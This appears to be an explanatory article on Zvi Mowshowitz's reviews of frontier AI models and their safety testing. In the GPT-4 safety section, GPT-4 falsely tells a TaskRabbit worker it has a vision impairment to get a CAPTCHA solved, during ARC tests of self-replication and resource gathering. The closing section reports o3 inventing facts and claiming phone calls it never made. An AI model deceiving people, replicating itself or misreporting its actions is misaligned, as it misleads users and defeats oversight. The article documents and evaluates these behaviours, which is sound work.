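# Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of frontier AI model releases, 2023 to 2025

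## Who Zvi Mowshowitz is and how he reviews a new model

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in a newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he has reviewed most major AI models soon after they came out. Each review covers one release in one to three posts. He gathers the developer's claims and safety disclosures, the model's test scores and early users' opinions, and ends with a verdict.

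Mowshowitz came to AI from games and gambling. Magic.gg, the official site for competitive play of the card game Magic: The Gathering, lists him in its Hall of Fame class of 2007 and credits him with winning Pro Tour Tokyo in 2001. In *Bet on it*, he told McKenzie about the rest of his career: professional sports betting, a failed personalised-medicine startup called MetaMed, a job at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, some crypto trading, and then COVID posts from February 2020 that hundreds of readers came to depend on. When the pandemic wound down, he joked that weekly AI posts should replace them, and readers held him to it. He publishes on Substack, and the posts also appear on LessWrong, the online forum of the rationalist community. He puts nothing behind a paywall, but asks for voluntary subscriptions and sells consulting time at $1,000 an hour. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz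 on sleeping on sleeper agents*, recorded in February 2024, he said that AI beyond a certain capability would rapidly create still more capable AI, and that almost all the possible results would be very bad, with everyone dead.

Readers need a few terms to follow the reviews. A frontier model is among the most generally capable models available when it comes out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Arena (first Chatbot Arena, later LMArena) is a public leaderboard that ranks models by blind votes, in which a user picks the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Developers report their safety tests and risk ratings in a system card, which some call a model card. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

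### From part of a roundup to a set of posts

Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-4 in *AI #4*, the fourth of his weekly roundups of AI news. The post has 33 sections. Near the start, one section covers OpenAI's announcement and the next four cover the system card, including tests by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group that looked at whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. Four later sections cover what people had and had not got the model to do. Sections on Microsoft's and Google's office software, image generation, jobs, regulation and jokes are placed between and after these. The post already had most of the elements of his later reviews, but a reader who wanted only GPT-4 had to search for the relevant sections.

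Mowshowitz gave later releases their own posts, including one at the end of 2024 on DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, he split the review into two posts, one on safety and one on what he calls mundane utility, meaning usefulness in everyday tasks. The safety post, *Claude 4 You* (2025), takes 119 minutes to read aloud.

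Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-5 in three posts in August 2025. The first, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, covers basic facts, benchmarks and the model card. The second collects other people's reactions. The third, *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*, opens with his own conclusions and explains how he chooses among the versions. That week's roundup, *AI #129*, summarizes GPT-5 briefly and points readers to the separate posts, which reverses the arrangement of 2023. Splitting the review is also practical, because he can go through a model card on the first day but needs some days of use to judge how a model performs in daily work. The series continues in 2026, and *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from that August, puts his output at five or more long posts a week.

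### How he puts a review together

He usually starts with the developer's own text, which he quotes at length and argues with. OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI had chosen methods whose results it could predict, even where other methods might have worked better, which he considered a real gain for safety. He added that outsiders could not easily verify OpenAI's prediction curve. He also picked out a chart in the same documents that OpenAI had not emphasized. It showed that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched how often it was right before the final training on human feedback, but matched much less well afterwards. He suggested testing whether the same training also introduces other human errors, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and predicted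 that it would.

Mowshowitz next considers public benchmarks. In *DeepSeek v3*, he calls them "good negative selection" because a bad score reliably rules a model out, or as he puts it, "if your benchmarks suck then your model sucks". He does not think a very good score shows that a model belongs with the leaders. This is mostly because developers know the well-known tests and can train towards the skills in them, so a high score may reflect preparation as much as general ability.

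This is why he gives so much space to private benchmarks, small tests that individuals write and run themselves. Developers have less opportunity to prepare for these tests, but the tests are also idiosyncratic, so he tends to check whether a test's other rankings look sensible before he believes its ranking of the new model. He has also come to trust Arena less. By his DeepSeek v3 review, he thought it was a long way from "when Arena was the gold standard test", though still a useful data point.

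Mowshowitz occasionally cites prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a rough probability. GPT-4 did poorly on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high-school students take. Mowshowitz guessed that someone could get it to score at least 4 out of 5 by properly explaining what the examiners wanted, and he linked to a market on whether this would happen in 2023. He also included the opposing view of Michael Vassar, who thought the exam had revealed a real weakness in the model.

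Many of Mowshowitz's reviews consist mostly of user reports, which are short accounts, mainly from Twitter/X and his readers, of what happened when somebody tried the model. He says he filters them very little. There were too many for GPT-5, and in the second part of *GPT-5s Are Alive* he said he had cut more than usual but had tried to keep the proportions of the original sample. He arranged them roughly from positive to negative. He also comments on reports as he quotes them. The economist Tyler Cowen was delighted with GPT-5, and Mowshowitz noted below the quotation that Cowen had also been a big booster of OpenAI's two previous reasoning models.

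Filtering user reports lightly makes sense for someone with strong opinions, since this makes it harder to print only the users who agree with him. Mowshowitz also uses the reports to check the developer's documents. In his August 2026 conversation with The Cognitive Revolution, he imagined a developer whose model card shows good honesty scores, but whose users find within 48 hours that the model lies. He said this developer would have fooled, for one day, the twenty people who read model cards.

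He also uses the model himself, and had most of a week with GPT-5 before he wrote the third post. His own testing may be limited, though. He told 80,000 Hours that until about 2023 he had thought of himself as not very technical, someone who does not build things or study machine learning. For programming in particular, he relies heavily on other people.

He gives his verdict in words and has no formula for combining the evidence. He often frames the verdict as an answer to a stock question, whether the model is "a good model, sir", and explains it by comparing the model with named rivals and discussing particular uses. This is somewhat like the way he used to bet on sports. He told McKenzie that his group pooled all its sources of information and rules of thumb, and looked for bets where one of them showed an edge and the others agreed.

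### A worked example: DeepSeek v3

DeepSeek v3 is a useful example because the different kinds of evidence about it conflicted. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. It was also cheap to train, at a reported $5.5 million in computing costs. On public benchmarks it beat other open models and matched GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz called these scores "amazingly strong". Its Arena ranking was also impressive. Judging by the headline numbers alone, DeepSeek appeared to have matched Sonnet while charging $0.28 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with Sonnet's $15.

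DeepSeek v3 placed 22nd on AidanBench, a private benchmark by Aidan McLau that measures whether a model can keep producing different answers that still make sense. McLau said the model did much worse there than on similar benchmarks such as Aider, which tests coding. He suggested this was because laboratories often train on mathematics, code and academic material, which may raise scores in those fields but not on his test.

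A commentator who posts as Teortaxes blamed the test. He argued that AidanBench folds novelty and coherence into one number, so a repetitive model does badly however well it follows instructions, and he wanted to see the two scores separately. But he agreed that DeepSeek's models were very repetitive and called this a huge defect. Mowshowitz thought the model was presumably far better than its 22nd place suggested, but really was poor at what AidanBench measures. He added that the same flaw could raise its scores elsewhere, because most benchmarks ask for one right answer and so favor a model that always gives its single most likely answer. He thought such a model was less useful to someone who wants ideas or a way out of a dead end. If he is right, the flaw behind the weak private score also partly explains the strong public ones. The argument is plausible, but nobody in the exchange tested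 it.

On Håvard Ihle's private set of coding and machine-learning tasks, DeepSeek v3 scored about level with GPT-4o and somewhat below Sonnet. Mowshowitz found it odd that Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, did so well, but the other ratings made sense to him and he was inclined to trust the result. A user named Anton ran another private test, using 10,000 short prompts with instructions such as avoiding certain words or ending in a certain format. DeepSeek v3 scored 51.7%, GPT-4o 52%, Llama 3.3 70B (an open-weight model from Meta) 59% and Sonnet 64.9%. With that many prompts, chance should move a score by only about half a point, so the 13-point gap between DeepSeek v3 and Sonnet is real for this task, while the gap between DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4o is small enough to be chance. The test is a limited guide to overall quality, because Llama beat both DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4o even though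 Mowshowitz ranked it below DeepSeek v3 overall.

Lucas Beyer asked DeepSeek v3 eight times which model it was, and five of the answers were GPT-4. Mowshowitz did not think such answers showed that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, as some people inferred, because text in which an AI claims to be GPT-4 is all over the internet. He concluded only that DeepSeek had probably filtered its training data less than ideally.

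User reports were mixed. A programmer who posts as Taelin had a task that Sonnet failed and DeepSeek v3 completed on the first attempt. After more use, he decided that Sonnet was generally smarter, "but not by much", and that DeepSeek v3 was better than GPT-4o. He proposed using DeepSeek to go through a codebase piece by piece and flag what needed changing, and Sonnet to make the changes. Another user, xlr8harder, found that DeepSeek v3 struggled with nuance over a long conversation. Quintin Pope tried it on fiction and thought it was less creative than Sonnet but better at sticking to what the story had already established. In one scenario, where someone publicly breaks into abandoned cryptocurrency wallets, Sonnet was clearly better at working out how intelligence agencies would react. Several people found that DeepSeek v3 got stuck repeating itself endlessly.

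Mowshowitz judged DeepSeek v3 to be the best open model and the best at its price, not as good as Sonnet, and "plausibly on the level of GPT-4o". The comparison with Sonnet seems well supported, because Ihle, Anton, xlr8harder and even the enthusiastic Taelin reached the same conclusion using quite different tasks. The comparison with GPT-4o has less evidence, only two private tests and a few impressions, so "plausibly" is about as strong a claim as he could justify.

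### Weak points, and who reads the reviews

The users who send in reports are people who try a model in its first days and post about it, so they are not a representative sample. Many are programmers and hobbyists, and some appear repeatedly. Taelin is prominent in both the DeepSeek v3 and the GPT-5 reviews. Shako, a user Mowshowitz quoted on GPT-5, admitted that OpenAI should not design its product for "weird super-users like me". OpenAI's choice of early testers also shaped the pool, since Cowen had used GPT-5 before its release. Keeping the proportions of such a sample preserves its bias as well as its variety.

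Reviewing quickly makes this worse. Early users of GPT-5 often could not tell which version had answered them, because a router chose it for them, and the router and the usage limits changed within days. Mowshowitz acknowledged this in his review. Taelin held off on judging GPT-5 because he regretted posting too quickly before. Mowshowitz later argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the poor launch had distorted opinion of the model. His reviews also contain simple errors, such as a sentence about DeepSeek v3 that refers to 37 billion active "tokens" instead of parameters.

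Mowshowitz says he can't fully fact-check his posts because he needs to publish quickly and checking takes too many resources. He does not know whether he makes "too many or too few" mistakes. He corrects the web version when readers write in, so the emailed copy is less reliable. He also shortens and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, and tells readers to consult the original where it matters. By August 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, he was running finished drafts through an AI model to look for errors and weak arguments, which he found made the posts better but slower to produce. He stopped using one model for this because half of the errors it flagged with 99% confidence were not errors.

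He told McKenzie that he writes "a metric ton of words" and expects most people to pick and choose. That works for readers who just want the verdict, but anyone who wants to check how he weighed the evidence has to read the whole review, because he doesn't use fixed scoring. His verdicts are also hard to compare across years, since "good" depends on which rivals existed at the time.

Mowshowitz's opinions and income could bias his reviews. He told 80,000 Hours that people who directly advance the most capable AI are "doing a bad thing", and he reviews what they make. This view does not seem to bias his judgment of capability, and he warmly praised DeepSeek's engineering. He also accepts paid commissions, including for posts, and keeps confidences. He says none of his agreements prevents him from revealing that it exists, which gives readers some protection, but less than a list of clients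 would.

Published praise for Mowshowitz comes largely from people who have interviewed him. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said that Mowshowitz had spent as much time as anyone in the world following AI, and that he was glad of the update because he hadn't kept up himself. The Cognitive Revolution podcast calls him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". He made a record ninth appearance on the show in *Is o3 AGI?* and an eleventh in August 2026. There is a little evidence of his standing from outside this group. The writer Gwern included two of his three GPT-5 posts in *‘GPT-5’ directory*, a reading list on the model. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that people at the major AI companies and in national security read his work. Reaching those readers would matter more than any podcast appearance, but this is his own account, and he named nobody.

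## His verdicts on what each model can do

Mowshowitz judges each new model against the rivals available that week, so his verdicts make the most sense in date order. The table covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The last column gives the model he mainly used at the time, or a dash where that is unclear.

| Date | Model | Verdict | His default |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Strong on exams, except AP English | – |
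| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Ultra about level with GPT-4, Pro clearly behind | – |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Plausibly the best for many practical uses | Gemini and Claude side by side |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Close to Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Clearly the best for conversation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| April 2025 | o3 | Modestly smarter, much better with tools | o3 |
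| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Good for very large files, video and reasoning without tools | o3 |
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pleasant for tasks it can clearly handle | o3 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Better for most conversations; users prefer it for coding | Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Botched launch, but at least two models best in class | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | "Frontier only for the frontier" | – |

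### Exam scores and averages

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 largely through its results on exams written for people. Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* compared them with those of the older model behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, up from around the 10th, and 4 out of 5 on Advanced Placement (AP) calculus, up from 1. It scored 2 on both AP English exams, no better than the older model.

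Mowshowitz predicted that somebody could get GPT-4 to score at least a 4 in English literature. He thought the exam rewards obedience to arbitrary school rules, while the other subjects require answers that are right for universal reasons, and he had declined to take it himself for that reason. If Mowshowitz was right, developers could now explain those rules in the "system message", a set of standing instructions about style and task. Michael Vassar thought GPT-4 lacked the particular kind of creativity the exam rewards. If he was right, explaining the rules would not help much.

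The nearest test of this is in Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, where Harvard student Maya Bodnick described asking seven professors and teaching assistants to grade essays by GPT-4. She told them that either she or GPT-4 had written each one, and they gave three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a pass. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes first Harvard semester in humanities and social sciences experiment*, one essay analyzed a passage from Proust, and Bodnick used only the essay assignments as prompts. GPT-4 could therefore satisfy humanities graders without the coaching Mowshowitz had in mind, which fits his explanation better than Vassar's. But these were take-home essays graded by university staff, while the AP exam has timed essays, a fixed rubric and multiple-choice questions, so the Harvard grades support his prediction but don't confirm it.

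By December 2023 he was more suspicious of headline scores. Google said that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest new model, was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. Ultra scored 90.04%, against 89.8% for the experts. In *Gemini 1.0* (2023), Mowshowitz joked that so narrow a win was surely a coincidence. To get that score, Google had Ultra answer each question up to 32 times and used the consensus answer if there was enough agreement. Under the ordinary procedure, with five worked examples in the prompt, Ultra did worse than GPT-4. Mowshowitz added that GPT-4 could reach about 89% with creative prompting.

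Mowshowitz also worked out a rough overall score by averaging the benchmarks on which GPT-3.5 had a result. GPT-3.5 averaged 61, GPT-4 79.05 and Ultra 80.1. The 18-point gap between the two OpenAI models represents half a version number, so he counted Ultra's lead of about one point as roughly 0.03 and rated it at "4.03 GPTs". He raised this to 4.1 because gains get harder as scores approach 100%. The rating assumed that Google had not chosen the benchmarks to flatter its model, and he still expected GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's updated version of GPT-4, to lead in practical text work.

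That expectation held up early in 2024, when Ultra lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways in tests by the newsletter Understanding AI. But Mowshowitz had to correct his post because he had not at first realized how much of Google's demonstration video was fake. The video appeared to show Gemini responding live to a camera.

### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 in three sizes, with Opus the largest and most expensive. In *On Claude 3.0* (March 6, 2024), Mowshowitz put Opus in the same class as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Advanced. He said it could plausibly be the best model for many practical uses, especially coding and creative writing.

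The evidence at that point was good but uneven. On GPQA, a set of science questions designed so that a web search won't answer them, Opus scored 50% to 59% depending on the prompt, while people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65% to 75%. One user gave Opus 5,700 translation pairs between Russian and Circassian, a language with little text online, and reported that it then translated at a high level, a task GPT-4 failed completely. GPT-4 Turbo still beat Opus, 31.0 to 27.3, on a test of 267 Connections word puzzles from the *New York Times*. People who answered Mowshowitz's request for opinions mostly thought Opus was probably better than GPT-4, but not dramatically.

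He also estimated where the Claude 3 models would rank on Arena, which uses chess-style Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Anthropic's own comparisons put the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet about 100 points above Claude 2.1. He added that to Claude 2.1's Arena rating and got about 1220 for Sonnet, modestly behind GPT-4. Opus was stronger than Sonnet, so he expected it to finish ahead of GPT-4.

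Three weeks later, on March 27, Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, recorded that Claude 3 had passed GPT-4 on Arena for the first time. He pointed out that GPT-4 was over a year old and that everyone else had needed that year to catch up. The Arena ranking supports Mowshowitz's "best for many uses" only indirectly. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* gives some independent support, since it found that Claude had reached parity with GPT-4, though without major new abilities. Mowshowitz's cautious wording fits both findings.

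He was less accurate in predicting his own habits. He planned to put every query to at least Gemini and Claude for a while, and his gut feeling was that he would end up with Gemini. By June, even after OpenAI released GPT-4o, he considered Claude 3 Opus the best model for his own purposes, though he thought it was close and that others could reasonably disagree.

That June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed most of his doubt. He called it the "correct answer" for anyone who wanted to converse with a language model, unless they needed something smaller or with open weights. Two of his main reasons were that Sonnet ran about twice as fast as Opus and cost a fifth as much. He also gave more space to coding. In an internal Anthropic test of making requested changes to a codebase, Sonnet passed 64% of cases and Opus 38%. The test is the developer's own, but it is much closer to paid work than a school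 exam is.

This time his Arena forecast was wrong. He expected Sonnet to take first place, probably by a decent margin, though he warned that Arena had surprised people before. Early ratings put GPT-4o at 1287 and Sonnet at 1271, which means voters would prefer GPT-4o in about 52% of direct comparisons. The simplest explanation is that he overestimated how much Arena voters would like Sonnet. Arena prompts tend to be short, so voters may also have missed advantages that appear over a long conversation or a coding project, but the same could be said of almost any disappointing rating.

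### o3: a new default for six weeks

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It released the model four months later. Mowshowitz's post *o3 oh my* relayed o3's scores of 87.7% on the hardest GPQA questions, where its predecessor o1 had 78%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, o3 had raised the best result from 2% to 25%.

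The released o3 looked less dominant in mathematics than the December announcement had suggested. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025), Mowshowitz quoted Johannes Schmitt on new FrontierMath results, in which o3 scored slightly below the older and smaller o3-mini-high. Another small model, o4-mini, scored nearly twice as high as o3.

Mowshowitz himself praised o3 mainly for its use of tools. He thought it only modestly more intelligent than earlier models, but it could search the web, run Python code, read files and make images, choosing when to do each and continuing until it had an answer. One user, Mena Fleischman, compared it to o1 with several relevant search results added to every prompt, which people could already have done but was too much trouble to do each time. Mowshowitz agreed, and said he no longer had to weigh how likely a query was to fail and waste his time. He had used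 o3 on its own review more than any previous model, especially for questions about the model card.

He said he would now use o3 when he needed tools, Gemini 2.5 for giant files, video or hard reasoning without tools, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was definitely up to the job. He expected to use o3 "most of the time". With o3, he also no longer had to put up with the slowness of o1 and the more expensive o1-pro, which had sometimes led him to choose a smaller model to save time.

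Mowshowitz said he had not been coding lately, but he concluded from other people's reports that o3 was excellent at planning a program and finding bugs, and that another model should write the code. Paul Gauthier, who runs the Aider coding benchmark, got a result consistent with this. He had o3 plan each change and GPT-4.1 make it, and the pair set a record of 83% at a much lower cost than o3 alone.

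Reliability was o3's weak point. On Håvard Ihle's machine-learning tasks, o3 and o4-mini did best on the hardest problems, while Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.5 were more consistent on the easier ones and slightly better on average. Users also complained that o3 made things up, and one went back to Gemini 2.5 for this reason, even though he found o3 brilliant most of the time. Mowshowitz accepted this for his own work because he thought he was very good at catching errors. His recommendation was therefore better suited to an expert who checks everything than to an ordinary user.

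He stopped using o3 as his default about six weeks later, after Anthropic released Claude 4 in May. By May 29 he was again using Claude for most purposes, though he often checked o3 as well and sometimes Gemini 2.5 Pro. He still found o3's tables and lists practical, but said it was a relief to get back to Claude. Firmer evidence came from WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by two models. Claude Opus 4 went straight to first place there, over 200 points ahead of o3, which means voters would choose Opus over o3 at least three times in four.

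Ease of conversation is partly a matter of taste, though. One reader who tried Claude 4 after o3 called it a definite downgrade because o3 worked much harder at finishing the task. Mowshowitz had singled out the same persistence for praise in April. He had not withdrawn that praise, but he seems to have decided that most of his own queries did not need o3.

### GPT-5 and the "Reverse DeepSeek Moment"

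OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. GPT-5-Fast answers quickly, GPT-5-Thinking reasons first, and GPT-5-Pro uses still more computing power. GPT-5-Auto, which chooses among the modes, was meant for ordinary users. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and overhyped the product, and that the step up from o3 was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he judged at least two of the three main models, and probably all three, the best in their class. GPT-5-Auto did not excite him, but he thought nothing else offered as much at its price.

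He called the public reaction to GPT-5 a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". He thought people had overrated the Chinese model DeepSeek r1 in January 2025 because of its timing, its appealing app and a misleading story about its cost, and that similar accidents were making people underrate GPT-5. Besides the trouble with the router and the usage limits, many early users missed GPT-4o, which had flattered them. Many also judged GPT-5-Thinking by their experience with GPT-5-Auto.

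His more important argument is that GPT-5 was a moderate improvement on o3, released four months earlier, but a very large one on GPT-4, the comparison its name invited. Much of that larger gain had already come with o1 and o3. Peter Gostev tried a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do, and none of the code it wrote worked. Teortaxes suggested that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was short of chips and could have built another giant model, but had instead tried to make one that was both smart and cheap to run.

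The *Financial Times* took the opposite view in an article on whether AI was "hitting a wall". Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face told the paper that people had expected GPT-5 to bring something totally new, and it hadn't. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, said GPT-5 had been the central icon of the effort to reach human-level AI by scaling models up, and that the effort had failed. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, reported that GPT-5 was consistently mid-tier across tasks and stood out mainly for cost and speed. He thought AI companies were coming to see themselves as building infrastructure for products.

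Mowshowitz conceded Wolf's point but blamed the name and the many releases in between. He replied to Kapoor that the tests were of GPT-5-Auto, which OpenAI had designed to be cheap. This is a fair reply to the claim that progress had stopped, but a weaker one to the complaint about GPT-5 as a product, since OpenAI built Auto for most of its customers. He also saw no reason why earning money from ordinary products would make a company less likely to build much more powerful AI.

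Mowshowitz worried most that officials in Washington would conclude that AI had stalled, stop preparing for human-level systems and relax the export controls on chips to China. His evidence that this was happening was thin. He relied mostly on Dave Kasten, who said that many people in policy circles who barely used AI had been asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed, and on unnamed analysts in the *Financial Times*. Mowshowitz also weakened his own case by arguing that the administration had already chosen to pursue market share for American chips and models, and that GPT-5 was only its latest talking point. If so, correcting the impression of GPT-5 would have changed little at the top of the administration, though it might still have mattered for companies and undecided officials.

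Later releases soon contradicted the idea that progress had hit a wall. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in 2026. Gwern's *'GPT-5' directory* lists Willison's account of using GPT-5.2 to translate a whole software library from Python into JavaScript in four and a half hours. In November 2026 Willison published an article titled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months". Mowshowitz was right that the disappointment reflected the launch more than the direction of the technology. He did not defend OpenAI automatically, though, and the title of his December 2025 review, "GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier", limits the praise to the most demanding work.

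One reader of the GPT-5 post reread the 2023 review of GPT-4 and noticed how far the tests had moved, from AP exams to coding and doctoral-level questions. Mowshowitz explains why small gains now matter by drawing on a commentator named Simeon, who argued that rare failures block many practical uses. A model that succeeds nine times in ten may be useless for a job that a slightly more reliable one can take over completely, even though their exam averages barely differ. The same reader remained underwhelmed by GPT-5 and cited complaints that recent models still inserted random code into large projects and deleted things they shouldn't.

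### Comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that puts models from different years on one scale. It does more carefully what Mowshowitz tried with his "4.03 GPTs". A plain average fails when models have taken different tests, or when a test has become so easy that every new model scores near 100%. Epoch instead estimates one capability number for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

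score = σ(*a*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Only differences in capability affect the result, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

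Epoch's index ranks the models in broadly the same order as Mowshowitz does, from GPT-4 through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 led when Epoch launched the index in October 2025, which supports his judgment that critics had underrated it. But the index ranks o3 above Claude Opus 4, while Mowshowitz switched from o3 to Opus 4 in the spring of 2025. Mathematics may explain the difference. In Epoch's tests, Claude 4 was very strong on SWE-bench but less so in mathematics, which lowers its score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz was choosing a model for conversation and research, where weak mathematics mattered little to him.

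## His verdicts on safety testing and model behaviour

Mowshowitz reads a system card largely for how the developer carried out the safety tests, because users have little chance to check these themselves, though they can judge a model's capabilities within days. The developer runs most of the tests, on versions of the model that outsiders may never see, and decides what to publish.

Mowshowitz wants developers to test the same version of a model that they release. He also looks at elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. They can give the model better tools, rewrite prompts that failed, or fine-tune it (train it further for the task). If they try only weakly, they learn little about what determined users will later get the model to do.

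His most demanding standard is that a developer should rule out danger. A model that fails a dangerous task in testing might succeed with a different prompt or tool, so tests put only a lower bound on the danger, while a decision to release needs an upper bound. Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so a developer can only approach this standard, for example by testing a version without trained refusals and leaving a margin for error. Mowshowitz accepts this, and in 2023 he asked for "almost certainly" rather than certainty.

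### GPT-4 and a release on "probably"

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and become more robust. In one task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the broader task, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably" not yet capable of it.

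ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgment would require ARC to have both. Mowshowitz and OpenAI mostly agreed on method, but they differed on how to respond to these limits. In his review, Mowshowitz compared releasing a model that is "probably" safe to running an experiment that probably won't ignite the atmosphere.

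He was still very glad that OpenAI had run the test. Paul Christiano of ARC described the work as practice for later evaluations, and Mowshowitz fully agreed. He also credited OpenAI for asking forecasters whether the launch would speed up a race between AI companies, but noted drily that OpenAI did not wait the additional six months that the forecasters predicted would reduce this effect.

OpenAI seems to have been right that GPT-4 "probably" couldn't replicate autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the newer GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials of similar replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. Weak elicitation can also produce a zero, but it would be surprising if GPT-4 had been much better. This result doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, which was about what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4.

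### o1 and the wrong checkpoint

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. In the accompanying system card, o1 often did worse than o1-preview, the version released that September. On college-level hacking puzzles, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. In a draft of his review, Mowshowitz flatly refused to believe such results. He then learned from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training finished. Roon said the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

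In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's system card was not about the o1 model it had released. He called this "very much not acceptable", because the card is supposed to establish that the released model is safe. On December 11 he sent OpenAI his draft and asked which results applied to the released o1 and to the more expensive o1 pro. Two days later he had not received a substantive reply.

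He was right about the main problem but overstated how much OpenAI had hidden. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) described the model in its main risk tests as "near-final" and disclosed that METR, an outside evaluator, had tested an earlier checkpoint. Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the final o1. But the card said only that the production model's scores "may vary slightly", which is hard to reconcile with Roon's account. Mowshowitz also hoped that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had tested the released model, but their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes tests of a pre-deployment version and warns that an updated one might give different results.

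METR's results worried Mowshowitz more than anything else in the card. METR gave the model multi-step computer tasks and found that, after some work on its tools and prompts, it did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR also judged that about 70% of the failures were likely spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. Mowshowitz thought many of these would be easy to fix and that o1, especially o1 pro, might soon get well past two hours, "plausibly even 4+ hours". A METR researcher replied that the category of spurious failures was broader than he assumed, and that a small effort had fixed about half of such failures in earlier models.

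METR's later measurements use another scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated each model's chance of completing a task from the time *t* that a skilled person needs for it:

p(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is *h*, because at *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half. The two hours in the o1 card were a time limit for people, many of whom would have run out of time on the longer tasks. Matching their overall performance is different from completing half of all two-hour tasks.

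So nobody can check Mowshowitz's guess directly, but the later figures give it little support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in METR's first set of results, so o1's horizon was below the 59 minutes that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports for Claude. Kwa and colleagues later put o3 at about 110 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Mowshowitz's general worry has better support. METR itself did not consider its o1 result a good upper bound, and a developer that takes such a number at face value could misjudge a more dangerous model.

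### o3 and the problem of concealment

In April 2025, while o3 was his default model, Mowshowitz wrote a post called *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user, Peter Wildeford, had caught o3 inventing facts three times in about ten hours, once in an email it had drafted for him to send. Another asked where to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have phoned a café several times within eight seconds. Mowshowitz wrote that o3 didn't seem to lie to him, which he attributed partly to his custom instructions. Right after he sent the post out, o3 made up an answer about summer camps, and he added the incident to the post.

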